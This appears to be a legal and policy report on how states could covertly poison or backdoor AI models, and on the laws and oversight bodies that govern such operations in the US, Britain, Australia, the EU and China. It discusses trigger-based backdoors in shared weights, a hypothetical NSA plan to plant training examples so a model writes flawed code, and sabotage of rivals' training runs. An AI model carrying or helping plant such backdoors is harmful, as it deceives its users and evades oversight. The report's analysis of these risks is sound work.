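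This happened during the Cold War, when American newspapers repeated stories that the CIA had placed in the foreign press. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, examined such effects in its 1976 report. It concluded more generally that the government relied too much on covert action because it offered "a secret shortcut around the democratic process". A slanted AI model makes the old problem worse because, unlike a newspaper article with a fixed text and date, it can produce new versions of a planted story for years, in answer to questions that the agency never considered.

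The ban does not cover some harms, even if the agency fully expects them. Suppose the agency added a backdoor that made the model write insecure code for Chinese government offices, and the model sometimes did the same for American hospitals. The ban would not apply, because the backdoor would not influence political processes, public opinion, policies or the media.

The reporting rules have the same gap. The president must tell Congress about any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. The factors the president must consider in deciding what is significant include the risk of deaths, the cost, the danger to intelligence sources and the possible damage to foreign relations, but not effects on people in the United States. The president must also have a plan for responding if each type of covert activity becomes public, but the plan need not include warning Americans or repairing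 their copies of a model.

An agency could reduce these risks with a backdoor that works only in Chinese or only on certain networks. It could also test the altered model on questions that Americans commonly ask. But it could not be sure what would happen after other developers fine-tuned the model or trained new models on its answers. It also could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

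### What international law adds

Section 3093 does not bar a finding from authorising a breach of international law, but the affected state could still object or retaliate. It could object on the grounds of sovereignty, non-intervention or the ban on using force.

Governments disagree about when a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty. France has argued that any unauthorised penetration of computer systems on its territory may be a breach. Malzac (2022), an essay that favours more American influence operations, explains that US officials have argued that sovereignty is a general principle and that not every intrusion breaks a rule. If an American agency broke into the French developer Mistral to alter a model, France could call the intrusion itself unlawful, while the United States would look at what the intrusion did. Text that the agency placed on a public website would be a harder case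 for both governments, because the agency would not have entered anyone's system.

The rule against intervention is more widely accepted. In its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another state on matters that the other has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system and foreign policy. Persuading people usually isn't coercion, even when it is done in secret. Poisoning a model to make its answers more critical of a government therefore probably wouldn't count as coercion, but disabling the model that an election authority used to count votes probably would.

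In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They argue that the intended outcome matters more than the type of data. The United States might be intervening unlawfully if it corrupted data to dictate China's policy or take away a choice that belonged to China. There are few examples of how states treat such operations, so lawyers have to judge each one on its facts.

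Corn and Jensen think that poisoning data is unlikely to count as a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. That seems right for a chatbot that gives bad answers, but the conclusion would be much harder to accept if the poisoned model controlled a power station and people died.

They also doubt that the United States could justify sabotage as self-defence, because China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. They still conclude that carefully limited sabotage could be lawful, but say they are not recommending it.

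### Should the United States poison its rivals' AI?

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should use covert action to corrupt the data behind adversaries' reconnaissance and targeting models. A drone might then mistake American vehicles for something else. The attack would cost little, while the adversary would have to spend heavily on checking its data. Even a suspicion of poisoning might make commanders distrust their systems and return to slower human decisions.

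Conti thinks recruiting an engineer would be the most effective way to gain access, though also the riskiest, and suggests backdoors that activate only in particular conditions. Although the laws of war would not strictly apply in peacetime, Conti wants planners to follow their principles by targeting military systems, avoiding excessive harm to civilians and acting only when they expect a concrete advantage. The president would have to sign a finding.

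Conti's case is strongest for a model that only an army uses. But armies increasingly use versions of commercial models, and an agency that poisoned the shared original would also affect civilians. Conti concedes other risks. An adversary might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if the system killed civilians. Rivals could also copy the method, and the US military is vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

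A targeting model that misses an American tank may hit something else, and the people who planted the fault may be unable to predict what. A trigger would help only if it kept working as planned while the system's owner repeatedly retrained it. Conti also sees an opportunity in the many Chinese AI researchers who study in the United States. Recruiting them inside American universities or companies would be subject to the participation rules of Executive Order 12333 and would give those institutions reason to distrust their own staff.

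A more ambitious proposal would use sabotage to prevent any country from gaining a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a system of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this system, no state would race to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on the project and covertly degrading its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

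The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Critics think the comparison is misleading. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has agreed how much AI progress should provoke sabotage. A state may also not know how advanced its rival's AI project is, or whether an attack would do more than delay it. Three researchers at RAND, a think tank, also doubted whether states could reliably disable a rival's programme without starting a wider conflict.

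Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from spies. This reasonably answers the complaint about vague thresholds, but it does less to show that sabotage would work, since a developer with backups can restart a damaged run. Secret poisoning is a particularly awkward tool for deterrence because it works only if the rival doesn't know about it, and a rival can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about.

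The proposal would also lead rivals to see American developers as legitimate targets. The US government would then have good reason to put more people and monitoring inside those companies to protect them, and Executive Order 12333 contains most of the rules that limit what those people may do there.

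## What do the laws of Britain, Australia, the EU and China allow?

A developer that sells its models worldwide may receive orders from governments other than its own. Britain, Australia, the European Union and China can each make a developer disclose some information about its training. China has the clearest power to make a developer retrain a model, and the EU can demand changes that reduce serious risks, both under published rules. Britain and Australia can also serve secret orders, under laws written with phone and internet companies in mind.

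### Britain: is an AI developer a telecommunications operator?

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets out two main kinds of secret order. A technical capability notice requires a company to keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants, for example by decrypting a suspect's messages. A national security notice requires a company to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security. Only a "telecommunications operator" can receive either notice, except that postal firms can also receive technical capability notices.

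The definition covers anyone who offers people in the UK a service that helps them create, manage or store communications sent over a network, not just phone companies. A communication can pass between a person and a thing. A hosted chatbot fits the definition well, because the user sends text to a machine and the developer usually stores the conversation. Government guidance, the *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), calls the definitions "intentionally broad" and applies them to web-based email and cloud services.

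Under the same code, however, a website or app provider is an operator only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service. OpenAI could therefore be an operator when it runs ChatGPT but not when it gathers data for its next model. A group that publishes weights but runs no service has a good argument that it is not an operator at all. No court seems to have ruled on any of this.

Parliament widened the definition in 2024 to include a company whose system is entirely abroad, if someone else uses that system to serve people in the UK. An American developer whose model powers a British firm's chatbot might qualify. The trade body techUK objected that the change extended British jurisdiction over overseas companies and could make one company liable for what another does.

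### What a British notice could require

A technical capability notice can impose only duties that ministers have listed in regulations. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018) include duties to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" systems, so the government could make a developer redesign part of its chat service. But the duty must be meant to ensure that the developer, or another operator, can help when an agency has a warrant or similar authority to obtain information. A notice could therefore make a developer keep the ability to decrypt its users' conversations, but it could not make a model speak well of the government, because carrying out a warrant does not require that.

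A national security notice is much broader and can require almost any conduct that helps an intelligence service do its work. The law treats whatever the notice requires as lawful "for all purposes". Only an operator in the United Kingdom can be given one, so it is most relevant to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. A minister can't use a notice mainly to get something that needs a warrant, such as private messages. But a company needs no warrant to change its own model, so this limit would not prevent an order to add examples to fine-tuning data.

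DeepMind could also argue that it isn't an operator when it trains models. The minister must find the order proportionate and consider the security and integrity of telecommunications systems. The code gives modest examples, such as routing messages more securely or keeping a pool of trusted staff. The campaign group Privacy International fears, in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, that notices could make companies send false security updates, which would be much like secretly changing a hosted model. The wording probably allows an order to alter the copy of a model that serves one terrorist suspect, but an order to slant a model's political answers for everyone would be very hard to justify as proportionate.

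Before giving either kind of notice, the minister must consult the company and get approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, but applies the principles of judicial review, which usually leave ministers some room for judgement. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to approve the notice. A refusal at that stage is final.

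Without the minister's permission, the company and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists, except to the Commissioner's office. So the company's leaders would know about any change they had to make, but its users would not.

The 2024 amendments also affect how a company can respond:

- A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it with a judicial commissioner's approval.
- A company that asks for a review need not comply in the meantime, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The review can take 180 days, or longer if everyone agrees.
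- A new "notification notice" can make a company that has already helped with warrants tell the government before it makes certain changes to its service. This notice needs no judicial approval.

A developer waiting for a review could still train a better model, but it could not start encrypting conversations in a way that prevented investigators from reading them.

### Hacking: a judge for watching, perhaps not for altering

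A British agency would normally need an equipment interference warrant to get into a developer's computers without the developer's help. Intelligence agencies get the warrant from a minister, and a judicial commissioner must approve it first except in emergencies. The warrant authorises hacking to obtain communications or other information, so it could cover copying training logs or weights. An agency does not need a warrant if the developer consents, as developers do when they let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models.

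These warrants do not cover operations whose purpose is to change something. The *Equipment interference code of practice (accessible)* (2025) gives the example of a security camera. Officers who want its footage need one of these warrants. If they only want to disable the camera, they use other laws, such as the Intelligence Services Act 1994, even if they copy some footage in the process.

Poisoning a model so that it misleads a foreign ministry is more like disabling the camera, while a backdoor that sends the ministry's conversations to the agency is more like taking the footage. A minister can authorise operations under the 1994 Act without a judicial commissioner's prior approval. British law therefore requires that approval for some secret observation of training, but may not require it for secret changes, which can do more harm.

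### How Apple's secret notice became public

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice about encrypted iCloud backups, according to CNA's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The Washington Post revealed the notice the next month. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a later court filing confirmed the notice covered iCloud users worldwide.

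A few weeks after the leak, Apple stopped offering new British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional form of encryption for iCloud data (Privacy International, *PI Apple TCN Challenge*). Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*).

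In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued another order in September for British users' data, although CNA dates that order to July. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

The government continued to say that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that a notice existed. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner let the Home Office give that answer to a request for information about the notice, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). But on 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

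The judges in the Apple case found that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security, because anyone with even a passing interest already knew about it (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). They inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, and it had also let Apple brief members of the US administration.

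The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful or how much of its content the public may see. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. A ruling for Apple on that point could help an AI developer resist an order to redesign its service.

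Apple's notice became public because people leaked it and American politicians complained. The law didn't require anyone to reveal it. Apple's customers could also see that a feature had disappeared, whereas a developer's customers would have no such clue if it quietly changed its fine-tuning data under a notice.

### Australia: what is a "systemic weakness" in a model?

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and to anyone who develops software for such a service. That clearly includes a developer with a public chatbot, and probably includes one that only supplies the model behind it. Much of the British argument about definitions therefore doesn't arise in Australia.

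Australian agencies can seek a company's help in three ways. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels the company to give help it can already give. A technical capability notice can compel it to build a new ability to help. Both notices must serve national security or the enforcement of laws against serious crime.

The help can include handing over technical information and modifying a service, so an agency could demand details of a training run or a change to how a model treats a suspect. A notice can't replace a warrant where the law requires one. In the scheme's first few years, police reported dozens of voluntary requests and no capability notices.

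No judge has to approve these orders. The head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, or of a police force can issue an assistance notice. A capability notice needs the approval of the Attorney-General and the communications minister. The company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, and the Attorney-General must consider their report but need not follow it. In *Trust But Verify* (2020), James Renwick, then the government's independent reviewer of national security laws, recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices instead. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

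The main limit is that no request or notice can make a company build a "systemic weakness" into "a form of electronic protection", or stop it from fixing one. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness that a company selectively introduces into technology connected with a particular person, provided this is not likely to endanger other people's information.

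It is not obvious how this applies to a model:

- **A separate copy for one suspect.** Suppose the developer fine-tunes a copy that reports one user's conversations and gives only that user access to it. This would probably not be systemic, because other customers would still use the original.
- **A trigger in the shared weights.** The backdoor might activate only for one suspect, so the government could call it selective. But every customer would be using weights that contain it, and someone else might discover the trigger. If that person could then reach information that had been secure, the ban should apply.
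- **A slant in everyone's answers.** This would affect every user, but it may not weaken any "electronic protection", which the Act defines to include encryption and authentication. The ban might therefore not apply at all.

It is harder to say whether safety training counts as electronic protection. A court could reasonably find that it does where a model's refusals stop it from revealing one customer's files to another, because they then work much like a password. The court could also reasonably exclude refusals that only stop the model from explaining how to make a weapon, since these protect the public but not anyone's data.

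The ban is therefore more useful against a backdoor that exposes data than against propaganda. The Act also requires an order to be reasonable, proportionate and connected with a proper purpose. A company could make a strong argument that an order to spread propaganda does not meet these requirements, but it would have to do so in secret.

### The European Union: open access, with a gap for national security

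The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, more explicit access to training than any law in Britain or the United States. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, where the data came from, how they selected it and how much computing power they used. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

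The Act presumes such a risk if a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so officials can find out about a model before its training ends. The developer must also test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

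The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

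If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's availability on the market or withdraw it. The Commission might not explicitly order retraining, but a developer might have no other way to fix the problem. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand, though the developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

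The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict officials more than developers. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, but the rules do not generally forbid a developer from telling its users that the Commission has requested or ordered a change to its model.

These rules don't control European intelligence agencies, because the Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French army and the public both use a model from Mistral, the Act still covers the public version. But if a French agency wanted to watch Mistral's training in secret, French surveillance law would apply. Under that law, the prime minister approves surveillance after hearing from an independent commission. If the prime minister overrides the commission's objection, France's highest administrative court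 must review the decision.

EU law can apply even when a government invokes national security. In two judgments in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a state makes telecommunications companies keep or hand over data for its intelligence agencies. EU law is less likely to cover what the agencies do themselves, without ordering a company to help. Both cases concerned communications data, so they don't settle whether a state could order a developer to alter a model.

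Such an order might forbid Mistral to mention part of the model's training, even though the Commission could request accurate documentation of that training. France would argue that the national security exclusion comes first, and the AI Act has no procedure for resolving the dispute.

### China: published content rules and secret assistance

China openly requires developers to shape what their models say. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that, for example, incites people to subvert state power. Developers must use lawful sources of training data and take steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity.

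In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for these rules, and a later national standard built on those tests. A developer should not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. Automated checks must cover a random sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The finished model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions.

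The developer also needs two lists of test questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first list and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second list must include questions about China's political system, so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than just avoid the subject. This may partly explain the favourable slant that researchers have measured in Chinese models.

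In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities before launch. Officials can inspect it later and require the developer to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. If the model produces illegal content, the developer must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it. Regulators exercise these powers without a court's approval and must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

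The interim measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. The measures can still affect users abroad, because a developer may release the same weights everywhere.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. It requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. It does not list the kinds of help that agencies may demand, and nothing in it clearly excludes training data, weights or changes to a model. The general duty to assist does not depend on a court order.

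Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Some emphasise that the law also requires agencies to respect people's rights and stay within their powers, so a company may not have to do everything an agency asks. But a Chinese developer would have little chance of testing that reading before an independent court. There is no public evidence that an agency has used the law to make a developer alter a model.

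China's published content rules and a possible secret demand create different risks for a foreign customer. A customer who reads the rules can expect a Chinese model to be evasive or partisan about Taiwan, and can test for it. The rules give no reason to expect faulty code in a foreign ministry's software. A model's answers on Chinese politics, whether slanted or balanced, are therefore poor evidence of whether it contains a backdoor.

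### When two governments disagree

| Law | May the state observe training? | May it require changes? | Who approves? | Must it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: notices | Possibly, if the developer is an operator | Yes, to help with warrants. Wider changes are uncertain | Minister and judicial commissioner | Yes, unless the minister permits disclosure |
| Britain: hacking | Yes, with a warrant | Possibly, under other laws | Minister. A judicial commissioner also approves equipment interference warrants | Normally |
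| Australia: 2018 Act | Yes, for serious crime or national security | Yes, but no systemic weakness in electronic protection | Agency head or ministers | Yes, with limited exceptions |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | Yes, to ensure compliance or reduce systemic risk | Commission | Officials must protect confidential information. The developer can usually speak |
| EU states: national security | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Often |
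| China: content rules | Yes | Yes, including further training | Regulators | The rules are public. Officials must protect trade secrets |
| China: intelligence law | Probably | Unclear, but not expressly excluded | No court order needed for the general duty to assist | Yes |

A developer that works in several countries may be unable to obey all their laws. Suppose Britain secretly orders an American company to modify a model that the company also sells to US agencies. The British notice would forbid the company to disclose the change, but the General Services Administration's contract clause would require it to. The company could ask the British minister for permission to disclose the change. If the minister refused, the company would have to break one of the rules or stop selling the model to one of the governments.

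In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned major technology companies that they might be deceiving Americans if they weakened the security they had promised at a foreign government's request. Chinese law could create a similar conflict in Europe. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. If those bodies include the European Commission, a Chinese developer could need that approval before answering the Commission's questions about its training data.

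Britain's notices code requires the government to consider foreign legal restrictions and work with the company to avoid these conflicts. British courts can enforce technical capability notices against companies abroad if the notices concern interception or communications data, but not if they concern only hacking. The government still controls what the company may tell its home government. In a letter to the tribunal, which Carmichael and colleagues quote, two members of Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in detail with Congress.

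A developer could also train a separate version for each country. That would work for a rule about political answers, at some cost, but users can move between countries and businesses often build one product for several markets. Publishing the weights would make the versions even harder to keep separate, because anyone could use any of them.

If separate versions would not solve the problem, a company can withdraw a feature, as Apple did in Britain, or leave the country. A large American developer could probably do without the Australian market, but it could hardly leave the United States, where its staff, chips and biggest customers are. Its home government would therefore usually have the most influence over how it trained its models.

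## Who checks the agencies?

The main checks on a secret US programme to alter an AI model would be the agency's own lawyers, its inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress. All three depend on the agency to reveal the programme and describe it accurately. The surveillance court would probably never hear of it, the privacy board has almost no members, and an affected developer or user would struggle to sue.

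Suppose the NSA wants to read a foreign ministry's files. It pays a data supplier to slip 500 examples into a dataset that an American developer buys, so that the developer's next model leaves a hidden flaw in any code it writes for the ministry. Nobody at the developer knows. Because the aim is to gather intelligence, the president probably doesn't have to sign a covert action finding.

| Check | What it would see | What it could do | Main weakness |
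|---|---|---|---|
| NSA lawyers | The plan, as the operators describe it | Advise that it is illegal | The White House can rely on other lawyers |
| Inspectors general | The programme's records, once they know it exists | Investigate and report | They can't order the NSA to stop |
| Privacy board | Probably nothing, unless the programme concerns terrorism | Advise and publish reports | It has too few members to act as a board |
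| Surveillance court | Probably nothing | Refuse surveillance that needs its approval | Planting data is not surveillance |
| Intelligence committees | A briefing, if the NSA considers the programme significant | Ask questions and cut funds | Members can't tell the public |
| "Gang of Eight" | A covert action finding, if the president limits who receives it | Object in private | Its members get little help from staff |

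### Agency lawyers and inspectors general

The NSA's lawyers would probably be the first people outside the operation to review it. They could ask, for example, whether the model might write the same flawed code for American hospitals. If they called the plan illegal, the agency would find it hard to go ahead.

A determined White House can get round the government's own lawyers. After President George W. Bush authorised warrantless wiretapping in October 2001, a single lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote the opinions that supported it, and the White House refused to let the NSA's general counsel read them. But in March 2004 other senior Justice Department lawyers, who had concluded that part of the programme lacked legal support, forced Bush to change it by preparing to resign along with the director of the FBI.

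The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, S. 4615, would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, objects that these are the only intelligence agency general counsels the Senate now vets. Senators would lose a chance to ask them how they interpret the law, though the change would not affect the NSA's lawyers.

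An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can't investigate programmes they don't know about, and the NSA's inspector general learned of President Bush's wiretapping about ten months after it began. The director of the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence can also block an investigation by their own inspector general if they decide this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. They must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

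The House's version of the intelligence bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments already have, which usually include making arrests and carrying out search warrants. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued that such powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner and preserved the evidence, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The powers would help Fox investigate a suspected crime, but would not help much with a programme that nobody had mentioned to the office or that agency lawyers had approved.

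### The privacy board and the surveillance court

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is meant to have five members from both parties. It reviews what the government does to protect the country from terrorism, so an operation against a foreign ministry might fall outside its remit. It can demand documents from agencies and publish its findings, but it can't stop a programme.

In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, including Edward Felten, who had sat on the NIST panel that examined Dual_EC. That left Beth Williams, a former official in Trump's Justice Department, as the only member. A judge ruled in May 2025 that Trump had fired Felten and Travis LeBlanc illegally (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended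 that ruling in July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The two men were still trying to get their seats back in November 2026, when their lawyer told the court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

Williams was still the board's only member in April 2026, and no new appointment appears to have been reported since. Her term ended in January 2026 and she can stay for at most a year after that, so the board may soon have no members. Its staff can still publish reports under rules the full board adopted in 2024. Wyden dismissed one report, which supported surveillance under section 702, as the work of a Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).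 The report may be right, but without members from both parties, the board has trouble convincing people who don't already trust the administration.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance and searches inside the United States for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only from the government. The NSA would need the court's approval to search the developer's servers. It probably wouldn't need approval to plant examples through a supplier, because it would not be collecting anything from the developer. If the flawed code later let the NSA read the ministry's files abroad, that collection would normally fall under Executive Order 12333, outside the court's control.

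The court's role in section 702 surveillance is also uncertain. Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, after several short extensions. Surveillance can continue under the court's last annual approval, given in March. Companies that refuse to help risk fines of $250,000 a day, and the court has 30 days to decide any challenge, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, but Congress had not done so by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

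Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), written by a critic of the programme, points out that the court's ordinary powers over wiretaps and searches did not lapse. The government can still seek an order against an individual target by showing probable cause.

### What Congress can learn and do

The intelligence committees have a right to hear about significant activities in advance, but the NSA would have to decide whether 500 training examples were significant. Officials might consider the operation small and cheap, even though the model could have hundreds of millions of users.

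A committee that disliked the programme could question officials in private and try to cut its funding. But a member who loses the argument in committee has few ways to pursue it further. In May 2026 Wyden tried to amend the secret part of S. 4615 because of "deep concerns" about certain intelligence activities. The chairman ruled that he had missed a deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight. Wyden did not get to discuss the activities. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly for this reason, but could not tell the public what worried them.

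The committees also cannot always trace how agencies spend their money. According to the House bill, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the budget documents that agencies send to Congress, and only one agency has ever passed a financial audit without reservations. The bill would prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the committees (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). This could help the committees detect operations that nobody has briefed Congress about, since even those usually cost money.

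If the NSA's aim were to make the ministry's systems fail, the president would need a covert action finding and could limit notice of it to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in Congress and the leaders of the two intelligence committees. Other committee members must still receive a general description. Telling so few people can weaken oversight. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate Bush's wiretapping because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult anyone. An AI backdoor would be at least as hard for a politician to assess alone.

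Committee members also disagree about how adversarial they should be. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats who oversee the agencies, pushed to restore section 702 before the new Congress meets. Privacy advocates accused them of ignoring voters. Himes and Warner know more than their critics about what the surveillance achieves, but most of what they know comes from the agencies that want the surveillance to continue.

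Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and the administration has prepared for their investigations. In November the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Trump's order to contractors gives the White House a say in what they tell Congress and threatens them with the loss of current and future contracts. But a developer that withheld documents without a valid claim of privilege could face contempt proceedings, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman points out in IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the order.

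Neither intelligence bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to three on 20 May, and the House committee approved its bill, H.R. 9624, on 20 July. Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill. Members were still arguing over the defence bill on 5 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If Congress passes neither intelligence bill before its session ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

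### Whistleblowers inside an agency

An NSA analyst who thought the programme was illegal could take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the official in charge has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If not, the analyst can go to the committees directly, but must first tell that official and follow directions on how to contact them securely.

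Officials have withheld complaints from Congress before. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not pass it on to the congressional intelligence committees, because the Justice Department advised that it did not count as an urgent concern. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them it existed.

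A director can also delay a whistleblower by never giving the security directions. Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let an employee go ahead if the directions did not arrive within seven days. The bill's text applies this deadline to the director, although the committee's report describes it as a deadline for inspectors general.

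Section 306 covers complaints through the inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence community. It does not amend the similar rule for complaints to the NSA's inspector general, so the analyst would do better to go to the intelligence community's inspector general. Wyden welcomed the section but noted that whistleblowers would still have to let the director see their complaint, which could expose them to retaliation. The bill also leaves out protections that earlier versions contained, and Wyden's attempt to restore them failed by eight votes to nine.

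An urgent concern must involve something like a serious abuse or a breach of the law, not a disagreement about policy. A complaint from an analyst who thought the backdoor was lawful but reckless might therefore not qualify. Giving classified details to the press would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted public interest as a defence.

### Why a lawsuit would probably fail

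An affected user who sued would first have to show standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that they had not shown that the government was certain to intercept their messages, and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance that might never happen. A user who only suspected that the NSA had altered a model would have the same problem.

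A developer that found the 500 examples would be in a better position to sue, because it would have to pay to remove them and perhaps to retrain the model. But its records would lead to the data supplier, not to the NSA, so it would need evidence from the government. The government could refuse to provide it under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security.

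*FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) made the privilege harder to avoid. Three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of sending an informant to spy on them because of their religion. FISA lets a judge examine secret evidence in private to decide whether surveillance was lawful, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the privilege defeated the men's case. The FISA procedure would probably not have helped the developer, because it covers surveillance and not planted data.

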